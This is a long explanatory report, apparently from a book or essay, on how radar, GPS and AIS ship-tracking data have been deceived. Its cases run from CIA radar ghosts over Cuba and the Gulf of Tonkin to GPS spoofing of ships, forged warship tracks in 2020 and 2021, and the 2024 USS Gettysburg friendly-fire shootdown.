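The date is doubtful too. Poteat places the operation during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In 2014 he added that Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter the day before the operation. A newspaper report, *CASTRO ALLEGES MORE SUBVERSION*, describes an attack by Cuban planes on an American-owned freighter, the J. Louis, at about the time of an alleged CIA landing on the night of 21 October 1963. If that was Poteat's freighter, the operation took place a year after the crisis. TWZ's *Are Some Of The UFOs Navy Pilots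 Are Encountering Actually Airborne Radar* also describes submarines carrying out complex secret operations of this kind by 1963. The crisis and the attack on the J. Louis both fell in late October, so Poteat could easily have confused the dates.

The later date would help explain why the ghost was so convincing. Castro said the Cuban planes had been trying to stop the landing party, which he accused the CIA of organising. An air defence already hunting American intruders that week would have had little reason to doubt that the ghost was real.

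All these accounts come from the side that ran the deception, which knew what it transmitted but could judge what the other side believed only from intercepted speech. The technical claims are the easiest to accept because the physics is simple and Poteat reports that Soviet radar would detect and track the Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon, a result that disappointed his own programme. His claim that the crews tracked the ghost is also plausible, because the defenders launched fighters. The pilot's sighting is the weakest claim, and settling it would require an NSA transcript or a Cuban log.

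### What a second radar would have shown

A physical weakness of a simple repeater is that the false echo always arrives from the direction of the transmitter, so the ghost has to lie on the same bearing as the ship that produces it. Poteat recalls that it took some coordination to keep the destroyer, the submarine and the false aircraft in line between Havana and Key West.

That line works for only one radar. Suppose a destroyer is 40 km due north of a coastal radar and delays the false echo enough to make the ghost appear 100 km due north. A second radar of the same type, 50 km east of the first and fed an echo with the same delay, would show the ghost to the north-west, in the direction of the destroyer, at a range of about 124 km. On a shared map, the two reports would be 52 km apart. Both radars would show a real aircraft in the same place.

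An operator or software comparing the two radars would find either two separate intruders or a single impossible one. A radar on a different frequency may receive no false echo, and it then shows empty sky where the first one shows a fighter. The comparison fails if the second radar is out of range, or if its crew accepts the first radar's track over a data link.

To make the ghost appear in the same place on both radars, the CIA would have needed a second transmitter on the line between the second radar and the imaginary aircraft, and both transmitters would have had to adjust their delays together as the ghost moved. Each extra sensor adds to the work. Deceiving infrared equipment requires a source of heat, and deceiving a pilot with a clear view requires something that looks like an aircraft. TWZ describes NEMESIS, a US Navy system that attempts this on a large scale by linking decoys,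 drones and unmanned vessels so that many separate sensors detect the same imaginary fleet or formation.

A pilot's visual report should be a strong independent check on radar, but the controllers off Havana had presumably told their pilot where to fly and what he would find, based on the deceived radar. He would have been a better check if they had only sent him to the area and asked what was there.

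None of this matters much if the deception only has to be brief. On the night before the Normandy landings in June 1944, British bombers flew repeated circuits over the English Channel, dropping strips of aluminium foil in a pattern that advanced towards France at the speed of ships, while small boats below added to the illusion. Operation Taxable imitated a fleet approaching Cap d'Antifer, north of Le Havre, and Operation Glimmer imitated another off Boulogne. Daylight would have exposed both fleets, but by then the real one had reached Normandy. Air & Space Forces Magazine makes the same point about electronic warfare in general, which usually aims to unbalance the enemy long enough for a larger operation to succeed. A deception that has to last for weeks gives the other side many more chances to check by other means.

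### The question from the Gulf of Tonkin

In August 1964 the US destroyers Maddox and Turner Joy reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. Only the ships' radar and sonar had detected the boats. Poteat's superior gave him fragments of the Maddox radar operator's log and asked whether the boats were real, or whether someone could have deceived the radar as PALLADIUM had deceived Soviet radars. Poteat later learned that the question had come from the White House.

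Poteat asked about visibility, the state of the sea, lightning, the boats' speed towards the Maddox, and other ships and aircraft nearby. He was told he would get nothing more. After what he calls "a fretful hour", he decided he had to take the operator's word that there were boats. The next morning's *Washington Post* reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam.

Poteat kept asking, and eventually learned that there had been severe thunderstorms and rough seas that night. The blips had never formed solid tracks or moved steadily towards the destroyers, as attacking boats would have done. He concluded that there had been no torpedo boats, and historians now generally agree that the second attack did not happen. Rough water makes both surface-search radar and sonar unreliable, so the sonar was a poor check on the radar even though the two had seemed to support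 each other. Poteat knew as much as anyone about false echoes, but without the weather report he could not recognise these in time.

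## False satellite positions at sea, from a 2013 yacht test to the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

PALLADIUM gave radar crews a false aircraft, but the crews still knew where their own radar stood. Satellite-navigation spoofing corrupts that knowledge as well.

How soon a crew notices a false position depends heavily on how the error begins. In 2013 researchers used false satellite signals to lead a yacht several hundred metres off course in the Mediterranean, and no alarm sounded. In the first days of the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, ships in the Persian Gulf had reported positions at an airport and beside a nuclear power plant, which any navigator would soon recognise as false.

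### How a false signal takes over a receiver

GPS is the best known of several global navigation satellite systems (GNSS). Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time at which the signal left. A receiver compares that time with its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light. Because the receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, every distance contains the same error:

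measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Shifting a signal's arrival time by one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

Anyone who can imitate the signals and control their timing can therefore choose the position the receiver calculates. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain that civil signals are easy to imitate because their format is public, they carry no proof of origin, and their data is highly predictable. They also reach the ground so weakly that a small transmitter can drown them out.

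INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from the tanker owners' association, describes a carry-off attack. The attacker lines up false signals with the real ones, raises their power until the receiver tracks them, and then shifts their timing, all without the receiver losing its fix. A cruder attacker jams the receiver until it has to search for satellites again, then transmits stronger false signals. An attacker can also rebroadcast real signals picked up somewhere else. INTERTANKO notes that the repeaters in airport hangars, which let technicians test equipment indoors, can do this by accident if their power is too high.

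A simple spoofer with one antenna gives every receiver it captures the same position, so ships spread across a bay can all report the same spot. Its false signals all travel the same path to a given ship. A ship farther away receives them later but with the same gaps between them, and its receiver treats the extra delay as clock error. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind in ship-tracking data from the winter of 2024–25, when dozens of vessels in the eastern Mediterranean seemed to jump to a small area at Queen Alia airport in Jordan.

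### How one ship's error spreads

Like the patrol boat in the first section, a ship with a false position also misplaces every contact that its radar reports.

Suppose a destroyer is tracking nine vessels and spoofing has shifted its own position 6 km too far north. The ten symbols it sends to the common operational picture, for itself and the nine vessels, are then all 6 km too far north. The distances between them are still right, so the destroyer's radar screen looks normal. A frigate with a correct position reports the same nine vessels 6 km to the south, and track correlation software may then show eighteen vessels. If the error were a few hundred metres, the software might instead merge each pair of reports, pulling the frigate's correct tracks towards the false ones.

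Some ships use a satellite compass, which works out heading from two GPS antennas. If the compass fails too, the plotted contacts also rotate around the ship. A heading error of 5 degrees shifts a contact at a range of 20 km by about 1.7 km.

Merchant ships spread the error through AIS, the automatic identification system, in which they broadcast their identity and position by radio. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that a spoofed ship may transmit a misleading position and, if it relies on AIS to calculate how close another ship will pass, get that distance wrong. Its crew can still use radar to prevent collisions, because they need only the other vessel's range and bearing to avoid it. A shoal gives no radar echo, so a ship with the wrong position can run aground on one even when its radar is working.

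### The White Rose of Drachs, June 2013

University of Texas researchers Todd Humphreys, Jahshan Bhatti and Ken Pesyna ran the yacht test aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre vessel sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. According to the university's Cockrell School of Engineering, they were about 30 miles off the Italian coast when they transmitted from the upper deck with a briefcase-sized device.

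After taking over the yacht's receivers, the team made its apparent position drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, or about one knot, as a modest current would. The yacht appeared to be sliding off its planned line, so the captain steered back. It had actually been on the line, and each correction took it farther away. At 200 metres of displacement, the team raised the drift to 2 metres per second. At 700 metres they stopped it, leaving the yacht on a parallel course. At those speeds the whole displacement takes about 11 minutes.

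The yacht was making about 15 knots, so the captain could cancel the slow drift by steering less than 4 degrees off the planned heading. Humphreys said that everyone on board could feel the ship turn while the chart showed a straight line. The crew had no reason to be suspicious of the turn because they had just ordered it. Both of the yacht's GPS antennas were receiving the same false signals, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

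Bhatti and Humphreys later ran the recorded data through a program that compared the GPS position with one predicted from heading and speed. The program missed the slow stage in all five runs and detected the fast stage in four.

The test showed that the navigation display gave the crew no sign of the deception, even when they were expecting it. It did not measure how long an ordinary crew would take to notice. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that the captain and crew knew what was going to happen, and that the captain had agreed to steer by the display. The yacht was also out of sight of land, and its instrument for measuring speed through the water was broken.

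The yacht test also gave the attackers unusually good conditions. They could measure the yacht's true position from on board, and a gentle attack requires knowing that position throughout. Humphreys said in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* that the team could have done the same from miles away by tracking the yacht with ordinary radar. A distant attacker would need low power or a narrow beam to avoid alerting nearby ships. A signal that shifts one ship's reported position by a few metres would make the reported position of a ship 5 km away jump by 5 km if it captured that ship's receiver too.

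### Ships at an airport, February and March 2026

In the 24 hours after the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, interference affected more than 1,100 ships, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf*, an analysis by the maritime intelligence company Windward. About a dozen ships, including tugs, appeared at Al Hamra airport in the United Arab Emirates and in the fields around it. Others appeared at or near the Barakah nuclear power plant or on land in Iran, and hundreds seemed to be sailing in circles. One large tanker waiting to load off Qatar appeared in six areas in a day.

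Lloyd's List Intelligence, another tracking service, counted cargo ships. Lloyd's List published the figures in *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* and, a few days later, *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise*. India Shipping News published a second count from Windward in *GPS Jamming rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*.

| Source | Period | Ships | Events | Typical length |
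|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windward | First 24 hours | More than 1,100 | Not given | Not given |
| Lloyd's List, first article | 28 February to about 2 March | 655 | 1,735 | 3–4 hours |
| Lloyd's List, second article | 28 February to 7 March | 2,694 | 3,719 | 7–8 hours |
| India Shipping News, citing Windward | 7 March | More than 1,650 | Not given | Not given |

These numbers are rough. The total of 2,694 may count some ships several times, since eight daily counts within Lloyd's List's reported range of 283 to 559 could add up to about that many. The share of traffic affected is even less certain. In AFP's *Why have 1,000 ships at times lost their GPS in the Mideast?* (2026), an analyst at the data company Kpler said that 1,000 ships was about half of those in the area. Windward puts the usual number at roughly 10,000, which would make the share closer to a tenth.

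Most of these sources call the events jamming, but jamming alone usually makes a receiver lose its position. If a ship's reported position is at an airport, its receiver has probably accepted a false signal.

Nobody timed how quickly the crews in the Gulf noticed. Raymaker and colleagues write that mariners would immediately recognise a position at an airport as wrong, which is surely right for anyone looking at the chart. A smaller event off California gives some idea of how quickly crews notice. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes how seven ships approaching Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026 radioed the port's traffic service to report GPS trouble. One container ship's reported speed had briefly passed 100 knots. All the anomalies and the crews' reports of them fell within the same hour. Six days later, the local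 harbour safety committee recorded in its minutes that a GPS test was the likely cause.

A Gulf crew that recognised a false position could look out of the window or at the radar to work out where the ship was. An officer ashore who saw a tanker plotted at an airport could tell that the position was false, but not where the ship actually was. Because these events typically lasted three to eight hours, the shared picture could stay wrong long after everyone knew about the error.

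On 10 March the false tracks became harder for distant observers to dismiss. Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War* that ships off the Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Ships heading for a strait look normal, and so few were really passing through by then that a few false transits could have badly distorted the count. Tanker transits had fallen from 50 on 28 February to 2 on 6 March, according to the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which issues warnings to merchant shipping.

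The tracking platform MarineTraffic exposed the false tracks partly by comparing them with the ships' reported headings. An AIS message takes its position from GPS but normally takes its heading from the ship's compass, so the heading provides a small independent check on the position. By 4 April, JMIC described the interference as sporadic and localised.

### Why the records contain mostly crude errors

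The interference in the Gulf was probably aimed at drones rather than ships. Ramsey Faragher, chief executive of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that the most likely source was neighbouring countries defending themselves against Iranian drones. A defender who wants a drone to miss has no reason to make a tanker's false position believable. Faragher also said that Iran had often been accused of manipulating the navigation of chosen ships to draw them into its waters and seize them. Luring a ship this way would call for a subtler method, like the one used on the yacht.

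Gentle attacks would also be mostly missing from the statistics. Raymaker and colleagues searched the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels for impossible movements, such as speeds above 60 knots. They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels. The anomalies recurred in 31 regions, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. To avoid false alarms, their method ignores displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and anomalies that affect only one ship. The White Rose test would have been excluded on all three grounds. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound, but nobody knows by how much they understate the true number. The 30-minute minimum also inflates their median episode length of 40 minutes.

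### What crews can check, and why they often don't

INTERTANKO considers a radar overlay one of the best ways to detect interference. The crew lays the radar image over the electronic chart and checks whether the coastline and buoys match. Crews can also compare the depth under the keel with the charted depth, take bearings on landmarks, or use dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its compass heading and speed since the last reliable fix.

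These checks have practical limits. Bhatti and Humphreys write that a ship's radar can detect the shore only within 20 km or less. They add that tides and imprecise charts often make radar echoes line up poorly with the chart even in normal conditions, so many crews don't try the overlay or wouldn't trust it. Depth readings help little over a flat seabed, and visual bearings require clear weather and a visible object.

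Inertial navigation uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to track a ship's movement without an outside signal. INTERTANKO warns that an inertial unit working alone can drift by up to one nautical mile an hour, or about 0.5 metres per second, the same rate as the slow drift in the yacht test. Such a unit would immediately reveal a false jump in satellite position to an airport, but a navigator could easily attribute the slow drift to an error in the unit itself.

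A position error can grow large without being noticed if the crew interprets independent evidence to fit the position on the display. In June 1995 the GPS antenna cable of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, and nobody on the bridge noticed. By the time the ship neared Nantucket, more than a day later, it was 31 km off course. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and minutes later the ship ran aground.

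A similar accident happened in Swedish waters on 22 October 2023. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) found that the ferry's crew relied on a single method of navigation and had inadequate procedures for losing the GPS signal. The ship struck a shoal at 05:13, sailed on, and ran hard aground at 05:24. The crew did not at first realise the ship had run aground. The report attributes the loss of navigation to an equipment fault, not interference.

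GeoGarage (2026) lists two accidents in 2025 as linked to interference: the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in the Red Sea in May and the collision of the tankers Adalynn and Front Eagle in June. The evidence is suggestive, but no official investigation appears to have published a finding that confirms interference in either accident, or in any accident in 2026.

The Antonia case is the better documented. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* describes abnormal positions in the ship's tracking data before it ran aground on 10 May. According to gCaptain, several ships in the Red Sea had reported hours of GPS interference the day before. Raymaker and colleagues found that false tracks from January 2025 matched the latitude of the Antonia's to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre. Such a close match seems very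 unlikely to be a coincidence and is good evidence that someone was spoofing ships there, but it doesn't show what the Antonia's officers were steering by or which warnings they had seen.

### Alarms that crews stop heeding

A ship's electronic chart must sound an alarm when it loses the ship's position. INTERTANKO fears that where interference is frequent, navigators will develop alarm fatigue, mute the alarm and carry on with the watch. Its guide offers this as professional advice, without measurements, but some crews do face repeated interference. Of the vessels that Raymaker and colleagues flagged, 213 had at least 20 episodes in little more than two months, though some of those ships may have been falsifying their own positions.

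The alarm is also a poor guide to danger. It sounds when jamming cuts off the signal, which any crew would soon notice anyway, but it can stay silent when a false signal smoothly takes over the receiver. A navigator who gets used to alarms from routine interference may come to treat silence as proof that the position is correct.

Many crews also lack the training to interpret what they see. In interviews about cyberattacks, mariners told Georgia Tech researchers that it can be difficult to tell interference from a broken receiver. Restarting the equipment is a reasonable response to a fault, but it wastes time if the false signal is still there afterward.

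### What military signals and better antennas change

Warships and military aircraft can use encrypted GPS signals. These are extremely difficult to forge in the way the Texas team forged civil ones, because an outsider cannot predict the code. Encryption doesn't stop jamming, and it doesn't fully rule out rebroadcasting, since an attacker can record a signal and replay it without knowing the code. The replay always arrives later than the original, so a receiver with a very accurate clock may be able to detect the delay.

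Civil signals are slowly gaining message authentication, a weaker form of protection that lets a receiver verify that the data in a signal comes from the real satellite operator. INTERTANKO calls this a step forward that will not solve all spoofing problems, and most ships would need a new receiver to use it. Humphreys, quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), says many ships still use only the original civil GPS signal.

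A receiver with two antennas can detect a simple spoofer by comparing signals, because the spoofer's signals all come from one direction, much as PALLADIUM's echoes did, while real satellites are spread across the sky. An anti-jam antenna combines several elements to cancel signals from the direction of the interference. An array of seven elements can in principle block six directions, so it works well against one transmitter on a headland but less well against many transmitters around a gulf.

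This equipment protects only the ship that carries it. A destroyer's crew with encrypted GPS and an anti-jam antenna may know their own position to within a few metres and still see a tanker displayed at Al Hamra airport, because that position comes from the tanker's AIS broadcast. If the tanker is within radar range, the crew can look for an echo where it should be. Beyond that range, they need another ship, an aircraft or a satellite image to find it.

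## Invented warship voyages in ship-tracking data, 2020 to 2021

Between August 2020 and July 2021, ship-tracking databases recorded voyages by nearly 100 naval vessels that had apparently broadcast nothing. The tankers plotted at Gulf airports in 2026, by contrast, were real ships broadcasting wrong positions from their spoofed receivers.

Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, described these tracks in Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. He had seen many false AIS positions before, including ships crossing Antarctica and circling in the Utah desert. Those were obviously false, but the new tracks looked entirely plausible.

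### How a track can exist without a ship

Tracking websites collect AIS messages from shore receivers and satellites. Some also accept data from outside contributors and pass it on to other providers and to paying subscribers. A contributor can send in an invented message without a radio transmitter. Ships in the area receive nothing unusual, but everyone who uses the data sees a false track.

Bergman first came across the method in faked tracks of sailing boats. In 2019 and 2020, groups of boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the data came from shore antennas, which typically reach 60 miles at most. The boats' names led to a website that ran simulated races. Its organiser had generated a realistic track for every competitor and fed them all into a public AIS site. A hobbyist could therefore invent a convincing voyage.

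### From nine Swedish ships to nearly a hundred

The warship investigation began with an article in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. On 4 and 5 February 2021, nine Swedish naval vessels appeared to be on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The navy told the paper that the positions were false and mentioned others near Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

Bergman found the nine tracks with help from Orbcomm and Spire, two companies that supply AIS data. The messages looked genuine at first. AIS messages contain much more than the name, position, course and speed shown on a ship's display, because the protocol also has to coordinate transmissions between vessels. Bergman found a pattern specific to the fakes in this extra data. He did not publish the details, which makes it harder for a forger to remove the pattern but also prevents outsiders from repeating the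 search.

He then queried Global Fishing Watch's worldwide database for the same pattern and found nearly 100 US and European naval vessels, with tracks dating from 27 August 2020 to 15 July 2021. Hardly any civilian ships matched. Many of the warships had normal messages at some times and suspect ones at others, so a peculiarity of some naval transmitter doesn't easily explain why the matches were nearly all warships.

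The suspect positions all came from shore receivers, not satellites. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because heavy radio traffic in European waters interferes with satellite reception (SkyTruth, 2023). The receivers' locations were stronger evidence, since one position near Kiel, Germany, had supposedly been picked up by an antenna in Gdynia, Poland, more than 300 miles away. However, other false positions came from receivers close to the ship's supposed location, so a range check alone would have missed them.

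The search was also limited to fakes that shared the Swedish pattern, so voyages forged with different software could remain undiscovered.

### Empty sea where the ships should have been

A matching pattern made a track suspicious but did not show whether the ship had been there. Bergman checked the tracks against images from two types of European Space Agency satellite, which are independent of AIS. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud and reliably detects vessels longer than 50 metres. Sentinel-2 takes optical pictures with a resolution of 10 metres but needs a clear sky.

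The first worked example is USNS Bruce C. Heezen, a US survey ship 100 metres long. Its track crossed the North Sea and entered the Baltic between 17 and 23 September 2020. A Sentinel-1 image from 18 September shows no ship at the Heezen's reported position, though two Norwegian trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long, are clearly visible. On 27 September the ship transmitted a normal AIS position off Virginia. Getting there from the entrance to the Baltic in four days would have meant covering at least 3,400 nautical miles at about 35 knots, roughly twice the speed of a ship of this type.

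On 17 September 2020, ship-tracking data showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth leading a flotilla about 20 miles off Ireland, with two other British warships, two Dutch warships and a Belgian frigate. A Sentinel-2 satellite image from that day shows none of the six, although the 283-metre carrier would span about 28 pixels and even the 122-metre frigate would span about 12. Photographs and news reports placed the ships in port elsewhere.

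Bergman confirmed false tracks for 15 vessels from seven countries in this way. Every available image of a position flagged by the query showed empty sea. He also checked the same vessels at times when their messages looked normal, and each image showed a ship at the reported position. This rules out poor satellite detection of these ships as the explanation for the empty images.

The query's remaining 80 or so matches are unconfirmed, but most are probably fake. If one in five of all the matches had been genuine, the chance of all 15 that Bergman could check being fake would have been 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 3.5 per cent. This assumes that the vessels Bergman could check were typical of the rest.

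Most of the other tracks could not be confirmed as false because no satellite passed at the right time. Sentinel-1 imaged each part of Europe about every other day, so a six-day track like the Heezen's would coincide with about three passes, while a three-hour track had only about a 6 per cent chance of coinciding with one. Ship-tracking data placed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad on 26 November 2020, but the track was so short that no satellite imaged the area in that time. Bergman doubts the track because a real incursion would probably have caused a confrontation and made the news. That argument is reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence than a satellite image showing no ship at the reported position.

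### Months for some tracks, hours for others

The false tracks off Karlskrona appeared just over five months after the earliest suspected false track. The public learned about them later. Bateman (2021), in *HMS Defender*, dates the Swedish armed forces' statement to March, at least six months after the earliest suspected track. Bergman's wider findings appeared in July, nearly eleven months after that track, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory (2021).

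| False track | First appearance | First known public correction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest suspected track | 27 August 2020 | July 2021 | About 11 months |
| Queen Elizabeth flotilla | 17 September 2020 | July 2021 | About 10 months |
| Nine Swedish vessels | 4 February 2021 | By March 2021 | Under 2 months |
| HMS Defender and HNLMS Evertsen | 18 June 2021 | 21 June 2021 | 3 days |
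| USS Ross | 29 June 2021 | 29 June 2021 | A few hours |

The long delays had little to do with missing evidence. The image that disproved the Queen Elizabeth track dates from the same day as the track, but nobody had a reason to compare the two. Once Bergman knew the pattern, he could search months of stored data for every voyage that shared it. Such a search works well for cleaning up a database, but it comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a false track.

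### HMS Defender and the webcam

The false voyage of the British destroyer HMS Defender was exposed much faster. Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen arrived in Odessa, Ukraine, on 18 June 2021. That night the website MarineTraffic showed them leaving and sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships still at the quay, about 180 miles away.

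USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified* exposed the track as false the following Monday. By then, the ships' real location was already known "in defense circles, and local media", according to USNI News as quoted in SOFREP's *What Really Happened to the British HMS Defender in the Black Sea*.

The receiver's location also suggested that the positions were false. According to TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*, they had reached MarineTraffic from a receiver at Chornomorsk, close to Odessa. To reach it from off Sevastopol, Defender's signal would have had to travel roughly three times the normal range of a shore antenna. A display that named the receiver beside each position would have let any user notice this without a webcam.

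On 29 June, MarineTraffic and another site, VesselFinder, also falsely placed the destroyer USS Ross five miles off Crimea with a Ukrainian patrol boat, which caused a stir among amateur analysts online. The agreement between the sites was weak evidence, because tracking sites share data. A webcam again showed the ship in Odessa, and the official account of the naval exercise it was attending confirmed this within hours. Observers had also seen the Defender story a week earlier, so they knew where to look.

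Goward (2021), in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*, points out that no other vessels seemed to be affected. False satellite signals around Odessa harbour would probably have displaced the neighbouring ships too, so the false positions more likely went straight into the AIS data.

These corrections were quick because the ships were in a port with a public camera. On 23 June, Defender actually left Odessa and sailed past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. Defender was broadcasting AIS for much of the passage. Bergman argues that if it had not been, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring threateningly. The webcam could not have disproved such a track, because the ship was no longer in port.

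### What the navies knew

These intervals all measure how long the false tracks took to be noticed publicly. The navies knew where their own ships were, so anyone there watching the public feeds could have dismissed the tracks at once. In the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, Britain's Ministry of Defence said it was aware of the false carrier-group tracks and that they had no "operational impact", but it did not say when it became aware. It is not publicly known whether the false tracks entered any military common operational picture or, if they did, how long they stayed there.

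Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told the BBC that the military effect was limited because warships would never use AIS in times of tension or war. He thought AIS was useful to captains mainly for finding merchant ships. An experienced officer would therefore be suspicious of an enemy carrier that appeared to be broadcasting its position. But in peacetime warships do use AIS in busy waters, and the US Navy has done so more since two collisions in 2017. Bergman found that the false tracks mostly appeared near ports and in congested areas, where a real warship might be transmitting.

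A false incursion is also easier to believe from far away. A Russian coastguard station near Kaliningrad could check its own radar for the Roosevelt, but an analyst in another country might have only the AIS data. Bergman worried mainly that someone could use such a track to support a false story about where warships were operating.

### Why people suspected Russia

Todd Humphreys, who led the 2013 yacht test, suspected Russia. He told the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory that the data fitted a Russian pattern of disinformation but that he could not "say for sure" who was responsible. *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also links this kind of AIS spoofing with Russian electronic warfare. It suggests that the Defender track may have been mischief, or an attempt to build evidence of hostile intent before the real passage. Anders Puck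 Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, told Bateman that the track was probably a message to the crews that someone was expecting them.

All of this is inferred from motive. Bergman said he did not know who had made the tracks or how they had entered the databases. In an interview carried by Iowa Public Radio (2021), he described a definite focus on placing US and European warships in the contested waters around Crimea. But by his own figures, only 11 of the nearly 100 vessels with suspect tracks were warships from NATO and allied countries shown entering Russian or disputed waters. Most of the tracks were in the Baltic and other northern European waters, and many showed nothing provocative.

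Two of the vessels were Russian. One, the Pavel Derzhavin, appeared to enter Ukrainian waters near Odessa on 20 June 2021. Russia could have included its own ships as cover, but a private prankster might have chosen them too, and the sailing races had already shown that faking tracks did not require a state. Russia remains a plausible suspect, mainly because it had the most to gain, but no published technical evidence connects it to the tracks.

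### False voyages since 2021

Later cases have mostly involved merchant ships whose operators had a commercial reason to lie. SkyTruth found four tankers that broadcast false tracks in the western Black Sea in early 2023 while they were about 400 miles away, near Russian ports. By then the group had automated its comparison of AIS with radar images. One tanker, the Tivy Gold, was missing from eleven images in which it should have appeared. Another, the Ginza, sent more than 12,000 false positions between 18 January and 5 March. An antenna at Kerch received some of them, which showed that the track was false and roughly where the ship was.

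The practice has since become routine in some places. In *Stats Snacks*, an analysis for the International Union of Marine Insurance, Huesmann (2026) counted more than 900 falsified voyages to the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair between January 2025 and July 2026. For over a year, they made up roughly 45 per cent of reported calls there. The false tracks imitate normal sailing patterns, so the ships appear to be loading legitimately in Iraq while they are somewhere else.

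Some invented ships are easy to spot. Seatrade Maritime's *The rise of AIS ‘trolling’ in the Strait of Hormuz* describes ships in 2026 with erratic tracks and names such as Jersey Devil 404 and Opium Cargo. Their source is unknown and they have no obvious purpose. States also continue to accuse one another of faking ship locations. Reuters' *Philippines Accuses Chinese Vessel of Spoofing Location in Northern Waters* (2026) reports that in September the Philippine Coast Guard said a Chinese research vessel had faked its location while loitering near Taiwan.

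### Signing AIS messages

Humphreys recommended adding a digital signature to every AIS message. The sender would create the signature with a secret key, and anyone could check it with a matching public key. A message an outsider sent in the Queen Elizabeth's name would then lack a valid signature.

The lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland tested signed AIS messages in September 2024 and reported the results in *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026). They used the VHF data exchange system (VDES), a newer radio system that includes AIS and adds faster channels. They broadcast an ordinary AIS message describing a virtual buoy, which exists only on electronic charts, and sent the signature separately on a VDES channel. The signature also covered the time of transmission, so that nobody could record the message and later replay it as new.

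The team then sent an unsigned forged message that reported the buoy as a south mark instead of a north mark, which tells ships to pass to its north. The test receiver rejected it, but the ship's own equipment could not read signatures and immediately displayed the wrong mark.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, changed its rules to let ships carry VDES instead of AIS from 1 January 2028. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) presents authentication as one of the benefits. But DNV's *IMO MSC 111* notes that the switch is voluntary, and the amendments in IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) do not themselves require ships to sign their messages. Unsigned messages will therefore probably be normal for years and no reason for suspicion.

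Signatures would help against invented warships only if the tracking companies also checked them, because the false voyages of 2020 and 2021 apparently entered the data without passing between ships by radio. Signatures would help less against the tankers, because an operator who feeds a false position into the ship's own transmitter would send it out with a valid signature.

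## How USS Gettysburg mistook friendly jets for missiles in 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second narrowly missed another Super Hornet. Gettysburg's radar had detected real aircraft, but the ship's operational picture did not show that they were friendly. This error differed from the invented voyages of 2020 and 2021, which had put nonexistent ships on the map.

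The Navy published its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The summary doesn't mention the equipment, which the full investigation covers at length.

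### The night of 21 December

The Truman and its escorts had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed force in Yemen that had been attacking ships. The cruiser Gettysburg directed the group's defence against aircraft and missiles. On 21 December the group launched its first strike on Yemen, and the Houthis replied sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

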